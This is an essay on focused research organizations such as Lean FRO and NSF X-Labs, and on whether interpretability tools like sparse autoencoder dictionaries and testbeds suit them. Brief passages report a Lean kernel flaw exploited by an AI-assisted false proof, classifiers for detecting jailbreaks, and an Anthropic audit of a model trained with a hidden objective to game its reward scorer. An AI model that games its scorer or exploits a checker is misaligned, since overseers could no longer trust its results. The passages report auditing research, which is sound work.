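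Their own standard for true success is a "scaled revolution" across a whole field, like the one cheap DNA sequencing brought to biology. It is too early to expect that of most FROs. For now, it is fairer to ask whether outsiders have started to rely on what an FRO builds. The best example for answering that question is also the one closest to interpretability tooling.

### Lean: the nearest software case

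Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics precisely enough for a computer to check every step of a proof. A small program within Lean, the kernel, does the final checking. Most users also rely on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems that volunteers have built over many years. Lean is free and open source and needs no laboratory, so its problems are much like those of a tool for studying AI models.

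Leonardo de Moura and Sebastian Ullrich founded the Lean FRO in August 2023 with Convergent's guidance. Lean itself was much older, and de Moura had published a paper about it in 2015. *The Lean Focused Research Organization*, a set of slides by Ullrich from the FRO's early days, describes a five-year mission to make Lean handle larger projects, make it easier to use and automate more of proof writing. Users badly want this work done, but it rarely leads to a paper.

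The founding money included $5 million from Simons Foundation International, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). In July 2025 Alex Gerko, who heads the trading firm XTX Markets, gave $10 million, which Lean FRO and a new Mathlib Initiative split equally. AI companies have begun to contribute too. Harmonic donated $300,000 and says in *Powering the Future of MSI with Inaugural $300,000 Donation to Lean FRO* that its model uses Lean to verify its own answers.

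A 2025 talk by Joachim Breitner, one of the FRO's engineers, includes a team slide with 22 names. If each person costs $250,000 a year including overhead, the FRO spends about $5.5 million a year on staff, or $27.5 million over five years, which would be typical for an FRO.

By June 2024 more than 300 people had contributed to Mathlib, which had grown to 1.56 million lines. By September 2025 people had installed Lean's main editing software more than 100,000 times, though installations overstate the number of active users. Researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic now use Lean in their work on mathematics.

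It's hard to tell how much of this the FRO caused. Lean already had a devoted community, volunteers wrote most of Mathlib, and the AI companies had their own reasons to want a proof checker. Marblestone and Gamick chose Lean before its importance to AI was obvious, which suggests they were good at finding problems to work on, but we can't infer from that what would have happened to Lean without them.

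### Checking the FRO against its own plans

The Lean FRO publishes its plans, so anyone can compare what it promised with what it later reported. For the year to July 2026, it promised, among other things, that its document-writing tool would produce both PDFs and interactive websites, that a code formatter would be available in the editor, and that Lean programs would use memory more efficiently through stack allocation.

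Lean FRO's next plan, for September 2026 to February 2027, shows mixed results. The document tool now does both jobs, but the formatter has yet to ship. The team will spend this period designing the outstanding compiler improvements, including stack allocation, and will start building them in early 2027.

Slips like these are normal in software, and they support the founders' point about forecasting. The FRO now plans six months ahead instead of twelve because, in its words, "our field is changing too quickly to commit to a plan a year ahead".

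It has also decided not to build a debugger, although users keep asking for one. AI agents already find and fix many bugs, and the team expects a debugger to matter less every month. A four-year contract that specified a debugger would probably have required the engineers to build it.

Much of the demand for Lean's proof automation now comes from AI systems, so the FRO is rewriting error messages and documentation to suit agents as well as people. It also runs three AI projects. In Tau Ceti, mathematicians choose the targets, AI agents write the proofs and AI reviewers judge them. In Hex, agents write algebra software and prove it correct. Palomar is a public registry of results that Lean has checked.

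In 2024, Lean FRO set out to make it possible for Mathlib to grow to 10 million lines. Two years later, Anthropic generated 13 million lines for a single project, a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

### What Lean contributes to AI-found mathematics

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has long promoted Lean, explains how to read such code. When Lean accepts a proof, that is strong evidence that the proof establishes the statement in the code, but a person still has to confirm that this statement matches the one in the paper.

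Buzzard's example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A two-line Lean version can look right but apply to all "natural numbers", which in Lean include zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, that version is false. Lean would still accept it as a well-formed statement, although it would reject any attempt to prove it.

An expert would notice that mistake at once, but other statements are much longer. The start-up Axiom used AI to prove the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of a kind of symmetry. The file containing the statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of code, about 5,600 of which contain the definitions that matter. Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked all the difficult definitions. Lean's main contribution is that checking those 5,600 lines is still far less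 work than checking the whole proof.

In about 38 of OpenAI's 290 cases, the Lean code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and Buzzard has no reason to expect the remaining checks to fail. Because of a sign error, OpenAI has since retracted three of the papers that came without Lean code.

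The size of the code is also a problem. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines, his computer ran out of memory. He could confirm that the code compiled only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A free tool isn't much use to people who can't afford a computer that can run it, and this is also true of software that examines large AI models.

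### A flaw in the checker, and an hour to fix it

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an invalid AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean accepted it because it exploited a flaw in how the kernel handled certain complicated data types. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of "False", a statement from which anything follows, and reported it. The FRO published a fix an hour later, according to de Moura's account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

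Checking each proof with a second program that other people wrote offers some protection. One such program, nanoda, didn't have the flaw. But Lean FRO's *The Lean Language Reference* (2026) explains that nanoda had a different bug, and that Kumar showed a single malicious proof could exploit both. The FRO promised to pay for more testing and more independent checkers, and its current plan includes a simple command for rechecking a proof with several of them.

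Volunteers found this flaw, but a paid team was available to fix it. The fix could easily have taken much longer for a tool that depended on one overworked developer, as Neuronpedia did in early 2024. As more AI-written proofs depend on Lean, more people will have a reason to look for the next flaw. Lean will need a team like this for as long as anyone relies on it, but the FRO's mission was to last only five years.

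### Who takes over in 2028?

The FRO's five years, counted from August 2023, end in the summer of 2028. In its 2024 plan, the FRO said it wanted to become a foundation like those behind Linux and the programming language Rust, which get much of their money from companies that use the software. Neither of the two plans it has published since mentions a foundation.

If the staff cost $5.5 million a year, a foundation would need about 18 gifts the size of Harmonic's every year just to keep everyone. Companies have a reason to pay, but each would prefer that the others did. Mathlib is further along, since it already has an organization and $5 million of its own.

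In October 2026, Ullrich (2026) announced a second job as Chief Lean Officer of &Truth, a start-up that uses proofs to verify software, while continuing at the FRO. This could help Lean, because a company that depends on it has good reason to support it. But it also divides the attention of one of the FRO's two founders and may give &Truth more influence than other companies over a tool they all share. Any interpretability FRO would have to expect similar offers from AI companies and decide in advance which ones its leaders may accept.

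### Britain tries a residency

Governments have also started to fund FROs. Convergent and Britain's ARIA invited proposals for FROs in areas ARIA already funds, such as mathematics for safe AI, brain interfaces and programmable plants. Nearly 100 teams applied, and five won places in a six-month residency for founders to develop a full plan. One of the five proposed hardware that would help governments enforce rules on AI.

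A residency is a cheap way to find out whether a project suits the form, because it pays a few people to look for flaws in the plan before anyone commits $20 million. Marblestone and Gamick expected at least one British FRO to come out of the residency. Through a separate competition, the British government has given initial support to Bind Research, an FRO that studies how drugs might act on proteins with no fixed shape.

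### America's $1.5 billion version

The US effort is much larger. In May 2026 NSF announced X-Labs, which will spend up to $1.5 billion over ten years on independent research teams. The idea draws heavily on FROs. Watney had proposed 20 such laboratories, at $10–50 million a year each, in *Launching X-Labs for Transformative Science Funding*. Adam Russell, who runs X-Labs, previously worked at DARPA, IARPA and ARPA-H. He told Ruiz (2026), in *A New Model for Science Funding*, that he had followed the discussion since the early days of FROs and wanted to "bet on teams rather than bet on projects."

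A team first gets up to $1.5 million for a preparatory phase of nine to twelve months, which Russell describes much like a DARPA seedling. Teams that pass a go/no-go review get up to $50 million a year for two to three years, and NSF may then renew the best. $1.5 billion would pay for ten laboratories if each received the maximum for three years.

| | Convergent's FROs | NSF X-Labs |
|---|---|---|
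| Budget | $20–50 million in total | Up to $50 million a year in the main phase |
| Length | Three to seven years | About a year of preparation, then two to three years, with possible renewal |
| Intended result | A public tool, dataset or method | A new platform technology ready for private investment |
| Milestones | Teams revise near-term goals several times a year | NSF pays for each completed milestone, and teams can ask to renegotiate |
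| After the money ends | A foundation, government body or company | Outside support, a different kind of organization or, occasionally, more NSF money |

To receive the larger awards, a team must pass what NSF calls an autonomy test. The team must control its own budget, hiring, research direction and intellectual property, make decisions in days instead of weeks, and not share a board with a parent university. These conditions help protect an engineering team from a university's hiring rules and legal office, which can delay its work for months. Tying every payment to a milestone is riskier, given what Convergent learned, although the right to renegotiate should help.

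NSF has chosen five topics so far:

- scientific instruments for sensing and imaging
- connections between quantum systems
- AI for physical systems
- predicting what a biological sequence does
- computing at the limits of physics

NSF had announced no awards as of early December 2026. The first preparatory phase is due to begin this month, according to R&D World's *NSF's $1.5 billion X-Labs initiative promises flexibility but leaves key questions unanswered*.

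The plan has critics. Pierre Azoulay, whose work on ARPA-style agencies appears earlier, accepts that research grants are slow and conservative, but warns that independent institutes would develop hierarchies and rigid habits of their own. Other scientists fear that the plan will take money from ordinary grants. Correa replies that the money comes from the budget of NSF's technology directorate and amounts to about 2% of the agency's research spending. Accountability is also a concern. X-Labs will have unusual independence at a time when the administration wants more political control over grants, which makes NSF's choice of winners especially important.

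### No interpretability FRO yet

Nobody appears to have published a proposal for an FRO devoted to interpretability, though several organizations have come close. The Institute for Progress, where Watney works, proposed both X-Labs and a large interpretability effort but didn't combine the two. The Federation of American Scientists has published Correa's essay and a memo on interpretability. The White House's AI plan recommends long-term agreements with FROs for AI-enabled science, alongside the program that became AI Forge. Convergent is looking at what FROs could do about controlling AI systems, and the hardware team in the ARIA residency shows that the form can attract people who work on AI safety.

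X-Labs looks like the natural source of money, but all the obvious candidates would have trouble with its rules. NSF won't accept proposals that focus primarily on a testbed. It may be using "testbed" to mean shared physical facilities, but a team that wanted to build test models for interpretability would have to ask. NSF also wants results that go beyond papers and datasets, so an open dictionary, which is a dataset, would not be enough. It excludes technologies that already attract substantial industry investment, and a reviewer could easily point to the work at Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

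Philanthropic funding may be easier to get. Convergent's donors include Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both of which also pay for AI safety research. In September 2026 NSF asked the public to suggest further topics for X-Labs, so a group with a specific tool in mind could have asked it to add interpretability.

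## Would open dictionaries suit a focused research organization?

An open dictionary seems to suit an FRO in some ways, because building one takes a lot of engineering and the result is a set of files that anyone can download, with no service to maintain. But each dictionary fits only one model, large companies already give dictionaries away, and researchers have become less confident that dictionaries are the right tool.

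### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which turns an activation into a list of feature strengths, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild the activation from that list. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, give the two steps, in slightly different notation, as:

f = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + a

The activation x might be a list of 4,096 numbers. The encoder's weights, E, give each feature a score for how well it matches x, and b adjusts the scores. The function σ then sets every score below a threshold to zero. The result, f, has one entry for each feature, and nearly all of them are zero. Each column of D is one feature's direction. The decoder adds up the active features' directions, weighted by their strengths, and adds a constant, a, to get the reconstruction, x̂.

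Training adjusts all these numbers to reduce the loss:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

The first term is the squared difference between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the number of active features multiplied by λ, a constant that the builders choose. If λ is 0.1, activating another feature reduces the sum of the two terms only if it lowers the squared error by more than 0.1. A higher λ leaves fewer active features, which are often easier to interpret, but makes the reconstruction less accurate.

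The training loss doesn't measure what a feature means, so the builders work that out afterwards, usually by giving a language model some passages that activate the feature and asking for a label. They hope that the description of the activations with the lowest loss will also be the one that the model being studied uses.

Sparse autoencoder designs differ mainly in how they limit the number of active features. The oldest designs penalize the features' total strength instead of their number. TopK autoencoders keep only the K strongest features. JumpReLU autoencoders, which Google DeepMind uses, learn a separate activation threshold for each feature. Matryoshka autoencoders are trained to reconstruct the activation from a small part of the dictionary alone, and again from larger parts that include it.

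The Matryoshka design helps with feature absorption, a fault that *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) illustrates with pigs. Every pig is a mammal, so text about a pig should activate both a "pig" feature and a "mammal" feature. But two active features incur a penalty of 2λ. The autoencoder can reduce the penalty to λ by building "mammal" into its "pig" feature, and then its "mammal" feature responds to every mammal except pigs. A researcher who relies on the "mammal" feature will miss text about pigs without any warning.

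Transcoders and crosscoders are built from the same parts as sparse autoencoders. A transcoder takes the input to one processing step of a layer and predicts the output, so its features describe a computation instead of a state. A crosscoder reads several layers together, which helps when a model spreads one feature across them. Researchers use cross-layer transcoders, which combine the two ideas, to trace the steps a model takes toward an answer.

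### What does a full set cost?

Suppose a model has 32 layers and its activations have 4,096 numbers each. A dictionary of 131,072 features needs 131,072 × 4,096 weights for the encoder and the same number for the decoder, or about 1.07 billion in total. Builders often read activations at three sites in each layer, so a full set would have 96 dictionaries and about 103 billion weights. At four bytes per weight, that is 412 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

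If each dictionary learns from 8 billion tokens (words or parts of words), the training activations take up 131 terabytes for one site and 12.6 petabytes for all 96, about 30,000 times as much as the finished set of dictionaries. Builders can avoid storing the activations by generating them during training, but then they have to run the model again each time they train another version.

| | Worked example | Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma Scope 2 (2025) |
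|---|---|---|---|
| Models | One | Gemma 2: all layers of two sizes, some layers of a third | Gemma 3: all layers of five sizes |
| Weights | 103 billion | Hundreds of billions | More than 1 trillion |
| Stored activations | 12.6 petabytes | About 22 petabytes | About 110 petabytes |
| Who paid | | Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind |

The first Gemma Scope has more than 400 dictionaries with over 30 million features in total, or more than 2,000 dictionaries counting versions trained with different sparsity penalties. Many of the features probably overlap. Lieberum and colleagues put the computing used to train the dictionaries at over 20% of what it took to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Google DeepMind (2024) puts it at 15% of the computing used to train the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model.

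These shares are large, but GPT-3 is a small model by current standards. Its training took about 3 × 10²³ operations, so 20% is 6 × 10²². A rented processor that does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about 42,000 hours, which costs $125,000 at $3 an hour. Storage, failed runs and salaries would add to that. An FRO with $20 million could still easily afford the computing for a model of this size, and would spend most of its money on engineers. A university laboratory might find even the computing hard to pay for.

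### How dictionaries compare with simpler methods

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), the best-known test of dictionaries, used two Gemma 2 models. It took 500 concepts from the published labels of Gemma Scope features, which should have favored the dictionaries. Each method first had to detect whether a text contained a concept, scored by ROC-AUC, the measure that TrojAI adopted. Then the method had to steer the model to include the concept in its answers. Another language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of these ratings, so an answer that got zero on any of them got zero overall.

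| Method | Detection (0.5 is guessing) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of extra training | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction learned from labeled examples | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Dictionary feature, chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
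| Dictionary feature, chosen with labeled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Subtracting one average from another worked better than the dictionary on both tasks. It needed only 144 labeled examples per concept, which another language model wrote for less than a cent in total.

However, the dictionary's detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917 when the researchers ignored the published labels and used the examples to choose a feature. So the dictionary often contained a decent detector, but the labels led to the wrong feature. Wu and colleagues accept that poor labels are partly to blame, but the labels don't explain the whole result, because better detection didn't improve steering.

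Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tried better labels. They took posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where users tag posts by topic, and looked for features that were active on posts with a given tag. They discarded weak matches and kept the best 50. On several forums, steering with these features scored about as well as LoRA did in AxBench, but below prompting.

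This is good evidence that some features do what their labels describe, but weaker evidence that dictionaries now perform as well as LoRA. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the most promising features, whereas AxBench sampled concepts without checking whether they were easy. Jørgensen and Hansen also took the LoRA score from the original test, which used different concepts. Prompting did better on the new, simpler topics than on the old ones, so LoRA might have done better too.

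### Google DeepMind changes its mind

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including several people who built Gemma Scope, reported a test of dictionary features on a practical task, detecting when a user was asking a model for something harmful, even if the request came with a jailbreak. They trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, some with jailbreaks absent from the training set. If dictionary features are the concepts a model really uses, a classifier based on only a few of them should be unaffected by irrelevant details and work well on new prompts.

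A classifier with one feature couldn't fit the training examples. One with about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse on the new prompts. An ordinary linear probe on the raw activations was nearly perfect on both. The team thought its dictionaries might lack features for conversation, so it trained them further on chats, which closed only about half the gap.

The dictionaries did help the team find a flaw in its own data. The harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, and a classifier could have used those differences as a shortcut. But in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simpler methods could catch such problems about as well. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they admit that early results "initially tricked" them and that the dictionaries' advantages disappeared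 once they looked for strong alternatives.

Smith and colleagues gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority and suggested that the field had invested too much in them. They still thought dictionaries were promising for investigating mysterious behavior.

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that the harmful-request test provided little evidence about dictionaries, because even a perfect dictionary, with a clear feature for every concept, might not have beaten an ordinary probe. Marks expects interpretability to matter more where nobody has data that isolates the unwanted concept. For example, a classifier that guesses people's professions from short biographies may have learned to rely on gender. With a dictionary, a person can find the gender features and remove them without labeling any biographies by gender.

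That is a better case for dictionaries, though Marks concedes that deleting gendered words from the biographies also works well. One of the Google researchers replied that they had changed their minds because of several failed applications and a growing list of faults, and that if dictionaries were so good, it "should not be this hard" to find uses for them.

I find the reply hard to dismiss. The AuditBench results also support it, since sparse autoencoders added little there even though they should be well suited to finding an unknown hidden behavior.

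### Two training runs give two dictionaries

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same activations and changed only the random numbers they started from. With 131,000 features on a Llama 3 model, only 30% of the features appeared in both dictionaries. A complete list of the model's features should come out much the same each time, so they recommend treating a dictionary as one useful way of dividing up the activations rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

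Training on more data makes dictionaries agree more, but perhaps not enough. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared dictionaries trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. In one set of tests on a Gemma 2 model, only 2% of the features strictly matched those of the 500-million-token dictionary after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million. Yet the dictionaries trained on less data reconstructed the activations almost as well. The team also proved that dictionaries will agree as data grows if there is a single best set of features and training finds it. Nobody knows whether language models have such a set.

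The mismatch may matter less than it seems. Ghosh and colleagues cite work by Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that the unstable features contribute little to the reconstruction and fall into groups that do recur. Two dictionaries may use different directions to represent the same small region of the activations.

Researchers have also trained autoencoders on artificial activations built from features they chose themselves. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) report in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that autoencoders recovered only 9% of the true features in such a test. Artificial data can't show how dictionaries behave on a real model. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) point out in *SynthSAEBench* that such data meets the method's central assumption by design, so an autoencoder that fails on it is unlikely to succeed on a real model.

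Separately trained dictionaries differ, so results will be hard to compare if every laboratory trains its own. A shared public dictionary would make comparison easier, but it could also lead a whole field to study features that a second training run would not have produced.

### Measuring quality is itself unreliable

An FRO would need to know whether its dictionaries were improving. Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench for this purpose, with a grant from Open Philanthropy. It applies eight measures to a dictionary, including how well the reconstruction preserves the model's predictions, whether single features match known concepts, and how much absorption occurs. The first of these is:

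loss recovered = (H* − H₀) ÷ (H − H₀)

H is the model's usual prediction error, H₀ is its error when researchers replace the activations with zeros, and H* is its error when they use the dictionary's reconstruction instead. If H is 2, H₀ is 10 and H* is 2.4, the dictionary recovers 95% of the performance lost by zeroing the activations.

The team trained more than 200 dictionaries of seven designs and found that those that reconstructed activations well didn't reliably do well on other measures. Matryoshka autoencoders were slightly worse at reconstruction than some other designs but did best on five of the eight measures. Google DeepMind adopted the Matryoshka technique for Gemma Scope 2.

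David Chanin, who had helped build SAEBench, then audited it in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). Chanin ran the measures five times on the same Gemma Scope dictionary, changing only the random seed. One measure, targeted probe perturbation, deletes features tied to one concept and checks that other concepts survive. The dictionary averaged 0.094 on it at one common setting, where two dictionaries would have to differ by 0.083 for a single run of each to distinguish them reliably. When the test deleted 500 features, scores on this measure and on a related one, spurious correlation removal, fell as training continued, so an untrained dictionary would have scored higher than a finished one.

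Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both measures. The Matryoshka design won on five measures, including these two, so its lead is less certain than it first appeared. The most reliable alternative used 113 datasets instead of SAEBench's original five, but even that had trouble distinguishing close variants of one design.

Automatic labels have a similar weakness. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that the usual scores for how well labels describe features don't distinguish a trained language model from one with random weights. A random model has no learned concepts, so a high score doesn't show that a dictionary has found any.

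### What might replace dictionaries?

The cheapest alternative is to learn a direction for each concept from examples. Wu and colleagues released sets of these directions for 16,000 concepts, about as many as a small dictionary has features. Anyone can add a concept later without retraining the rest. But somebody has to think of each concept first, so this method can't discover anything unexpected in a model.

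Anthropic's Jacobian lens, from the spider example, also works without a dictionary. A thousand prompts are enough to build it, while Gemma Scope needed billions of tokens. However, the lens misses any concept without its own vocabulary entry.

Neither method does everything a dictionary is supposed to do. But an FRO plans for three to seven years, and in three years most researchers may well be using something else. A team should therefore be free to change methods, and its donors would have to accept that from the start.

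### Do dictionaries pass the tests for an FRO?

Convergent's first test is whether a project is engineering work with a clear end point. Training dictionaries for a stated list of models passes. Lieberum and colleagues describe problems such as reading more than a gibibyte of data a second from disk to keep a single training run busy, which are much more like industrial engineering than academic research. A project to "build a good dictionary" would fail the test because nobody agrees on what a good one is, as Google DeepMind says in the papers for both of its releases.

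It is less clear that one team has to do the work. The dictionaries for one model benefit from shared storage, code and settings, and crosscoders make the dictionaries more interdependent. But separate groups can work on different models, as they have with Gemma and Qwen, and ordinary grants could pay for that.

The team could check its progress on cost, speed and reconstruction every month, but not easily whether people understood models any better. It could meet a milestone based on SAEBench's weaker measures by luck, and meeting one based on reconstruction often wouldn't help users.

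Dictionaries have users. Google DeepMind says researchers have used the first Gemma Scope to study hallucinations and secret knowledge in models. Three 2026 studies described above, by Chanin, by Jørgensen and Hansen, and by Ghosh and colleagues, used Gemma 2 models. But in much of this use, researchers are testing the dictionaries themselves. An FRO should look for users who want to find out something about a model and would notice if the dictionary were no longer available.

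Losing funding would cause less trouble for open dictionaries than it will for Lean. A finished dictionary is a set of files, and storing 412 gigabytes costs about $10 a month at typical cloud prices, before download charges. A dictionary needs no maintenance while its model stays the same, but people move to new models.

### A dictionary ages with its model

Each new model needs new dictionaries, so Google's *Gemma Scope* page offers separate sets for Gemma 2 and Gemma 3. The dictionaries can arrive months after the model, as they did for Gemma 3, which came out in March 2025 and got its dictionaries in December. If an FRO spent its first two years building an excellent set for a model released in its first month, most people might have moved on to newer models by the time the set was ready.

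Researchers comparing methods often prefer an older model because others have already studied it, which is why Gemma 2 still appears in papers from 2026. People who want to inspect a model in wide use, however, need a dictionary within weeks. An FRO that served them would have to treat each dictionary as disposable and make the process for producing dictionaries its lasting result.

Existing dictionaries may make new ones faster to train. For the chat versions of Gemma 3, Google DeepMind started from the base models' dictionaries and trained them a little further, which was faster than starting again and kept the features comparable. Smith and colleagues had found that a similar shortcut worked about as well as training from scratch. But a chat model is a modified copy of its base model, so these results don't show that a Gemma 3 dictionary would help anyone build one for a model with different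 training and a different structure.

### A company may release one anyway

An FRO is supposed to build what nobody else has enough reason to build, and dictionaries meet this criterion least well. A donor who paid $20 million in early 2025 for a set of dictionaries covering Gemma 3 would have seen Google publish its own set by the end of that year.

Companies could stop releasing open dictionaries. In March 2025 Google's team was moving away from basic research on autoencoders, and it repeated in the Gemma Scope 2 paper that it is less excited about new designs. The team still made what it believes is the largest open release of interpretability tools by any AI laboratory. Outsiders can't predict from this whether the next Gemma will get a set of dictionaries, so an FRO can't assume either that companies will continue or that they will stop.

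The companies mostly publish dictionaries for their own models, which leaves a longer-lasting gap. Google's sets also cover only models of up to 27 billion parameters, while some open-weight models are many times larger. An FRO could offer dictionaries for models whose makers publish none. It could train them all with the same settings so that researchers can compare model families. It should ask each company about its plans before starting, and drop a model as soon as the company promises to publish dictionaries for it.

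Even then, a focused research organization would compete with small teams. Researchers filled the gap in Alibaba's release in about a month. If a university group can do the same for the next model, a grant of a few hundred thousand dollars makes more sense than a new organization.

### What could an FRO add?

Cheaper training is the most promising goal, and Smith and colleagues asked for it explicitly. Ghosh and colleagues' smaller dictionaries learned from 5 to 50 million tokens, while Google used 4 to 16 billion for each dictionary in the first Gemma Scope. If a user needs only reconstruction, the savings could be large. However, Ghosh and colleagues' experiment generated activations for the full 500 million tokens and discarded most of them, so someone still has to show that running far less text through the model works as well. An FRO could, for example, aim to produce a usable set of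 dictionaries for any new open-weight model within two weeks of its release, at a tenth of the present cost.

Some of those savings should go toward repeated training runs. If the team trained each dictionary five times and marked the features that recurred, users would know not to base a paper on the others. Google DeepMind includes a few repeated runs in Gemma Scope 2, but only for one combination of settings in each group.

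An independent team could also publish quality checks that a company has little reason to emphasize. It could compare each dictionary with prompting and linear probes, report the noise in every score, and give the same scores for a copy of the model with random weights. Better labels might help users sooner, given how much the detection score in AxBench rose when the researchers stopped relying on the published labels. Standard file formats would add less, since SAELens already loads dictionaries from many builders.

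This work is valuable but small for an FRO. Six engineers at $250,000 a year each would cost $4.5 million over three years. Even with a generous computing budget, the total would probably stay well below the $20 million at the bottom of Convergent's range. SAEBench came out of a fellowship program, and Chanin audited it alone.

A funder could start with one year and one recent model whose maker has published no dictionary. The team would cheaply train a set of dictionaries and give them to people investigating real faults in that model. Another group would investigate the same faults with prompts, probes and any other methods they chose. If the people with the dictionaries found nothing that the others missed, the funder could stop there, having spent perhaps $2 million and avoided spending ten times as much.

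## Would testbeds suit an ARPA-style program?

Researchers can usually agree on whether an investigator has found a fault that a tester planted, even though they can't agree on what makes a dictionary good. A testbed therefore gives a program manager a score to guide decisions. It is less certain that a tool with a good score would also find faults that nobody planted.

Testers can make sure they know the right answer in three ways. They can turn a program into a model, use a task whose mechanism researchers have already mapped, or train a behavior into a model and hide it from the people looking for it.

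### Turning a program into a model

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes software that translates a short program into the weights of a small transformer. One example program computes, at each position in a row of letters, the share of letters so far that are "x". The resulting model does this in two steps. One component marks each letter 1 if it is an "x" and 0 if it isn't, and a later component averages the marks up to each position. For "xacx", the marks are 1, 0, 0 and 1, and the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. A correct explanation of this model has to identify both steps and where in the model they happen, and anyone can check whether it does.

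Ordinary training would not produce such a tidy model. The model uses 14 numbers at each position: 12 for the input, one for the mark and one for the running share. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that most weights and activations in these models are zero, so a method that works on them may fail on a normal network.

Gupta and colleagues therefore trained more ordinary-looking networks to follow the same programs. During training, they ran a network on one input, replaced one component's activations with those from a second input, and compared the result with the program's output after the same swap. The letter program gives 1 and 1/2 for "xa", but if the marks are swapped for those from "aa", both answers should be 0.

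A network could pass this check and still do part of the calculation somewhere else. So the researchers also swapped components that were supposed to play no part, and penalized any change in the answer. In effect, the training minimizes:

loss = errors on the task + errors after swaps inside the circuit + w × changes after swaps outside it

The circuit is the set of components that do the work, and w was between 0.4 and 10 for the main models.

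InterpBench contains 86 such models, and training one usually took one to eight hours on a single processor. The circuit-finding method ACDC clearly beat a rival, node-level subnetwork probing, on 16 of them, although an earlier comparison had been inconclusive. A manager deciding which team to keep needs this kind of result. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) builds on the collection, using 84 circuits with 163 labeled components to test whether an AI agent can work out what each component does.

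But each of these models does only one small task, so they can't show whether a tool would find a political bias among the thousands of other things a chatbot has learned.

### Mechanisms that researchers have already mapped

A tester can also start from a real language model and a task that researchers have studied closely. For example, even small models complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary", and a 2023 study traced how one of them, GPT-2, does this.

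Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, use this task and three others in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Only two of the four were already well studied. The researchers chose the other two because they weren't, so that methods couldn't succeed just by suiting familiar examples. That was sensible, but it means that nobody has a map to compare the results with. For most of its models, the benchmark therefore scores how well a proposed circuit reproduces the whole model's behavior, a property called faithfulness:

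faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) ÷ (m(model) − m(nothing))

Here m measures how much higher the model rates the right answer than the answer to a contrasting input. If the whole model scores 4, the circuit alone scores 3.6, and the model with every component disabled scores 0, faithfulness is 0.9. The benchmark repeats this calculation for circuits of many sizes and reports the average distance from 1, so a lower score is better.

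A circuit can be faithful and still be wrong. The benchmark includes one InterpBench-style model whose circuit is known. Edge activation patching scored almost perfectly on faithfulness for the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2, with a distance of 0.02. On the model with the known circuit, its ROC-AUC was 0.28, worse than the 0.44 for picking connections at random. The two results come from different models, and Mueller and colleagues suspect that they gave the slow method too few examples. Still, a program that paid teams for faithfulness alone could be paying for wrong explanations.

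The other half of the benchmark tests whether a method can find a particular variable inside a model. When people add 17 and 25, they carry a one. If a language model does the same, a researcher should be able to copy the "carry" pattern from 30 + 47, where nothing carries, into 17 + 25 and get 32 instead of 42. Every method did poorly at this. The best result was 65%, in the most favorable layer of a Llama model, and results for a Gemma model were no better than chance. The low scores could mean that the methods are weak or that these models don't carry ones at all. The benchmark can't distinguish between these explanations, because the carry variable is only a hypothesis about how the models add.

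### Hiding a behavior from investigators

In 2025 Anthropic researchers trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. The objective was to get high scores from the automatic scorer used in training, even when that conflicted with what users want. Three of the four teams succeeded, according to the AuditBench paper (Sheshadri and colleagues). At least some of the investigators inspected the model's active features with sparse autoencoders, according to *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026), so they could examine its internals as well as its replies.

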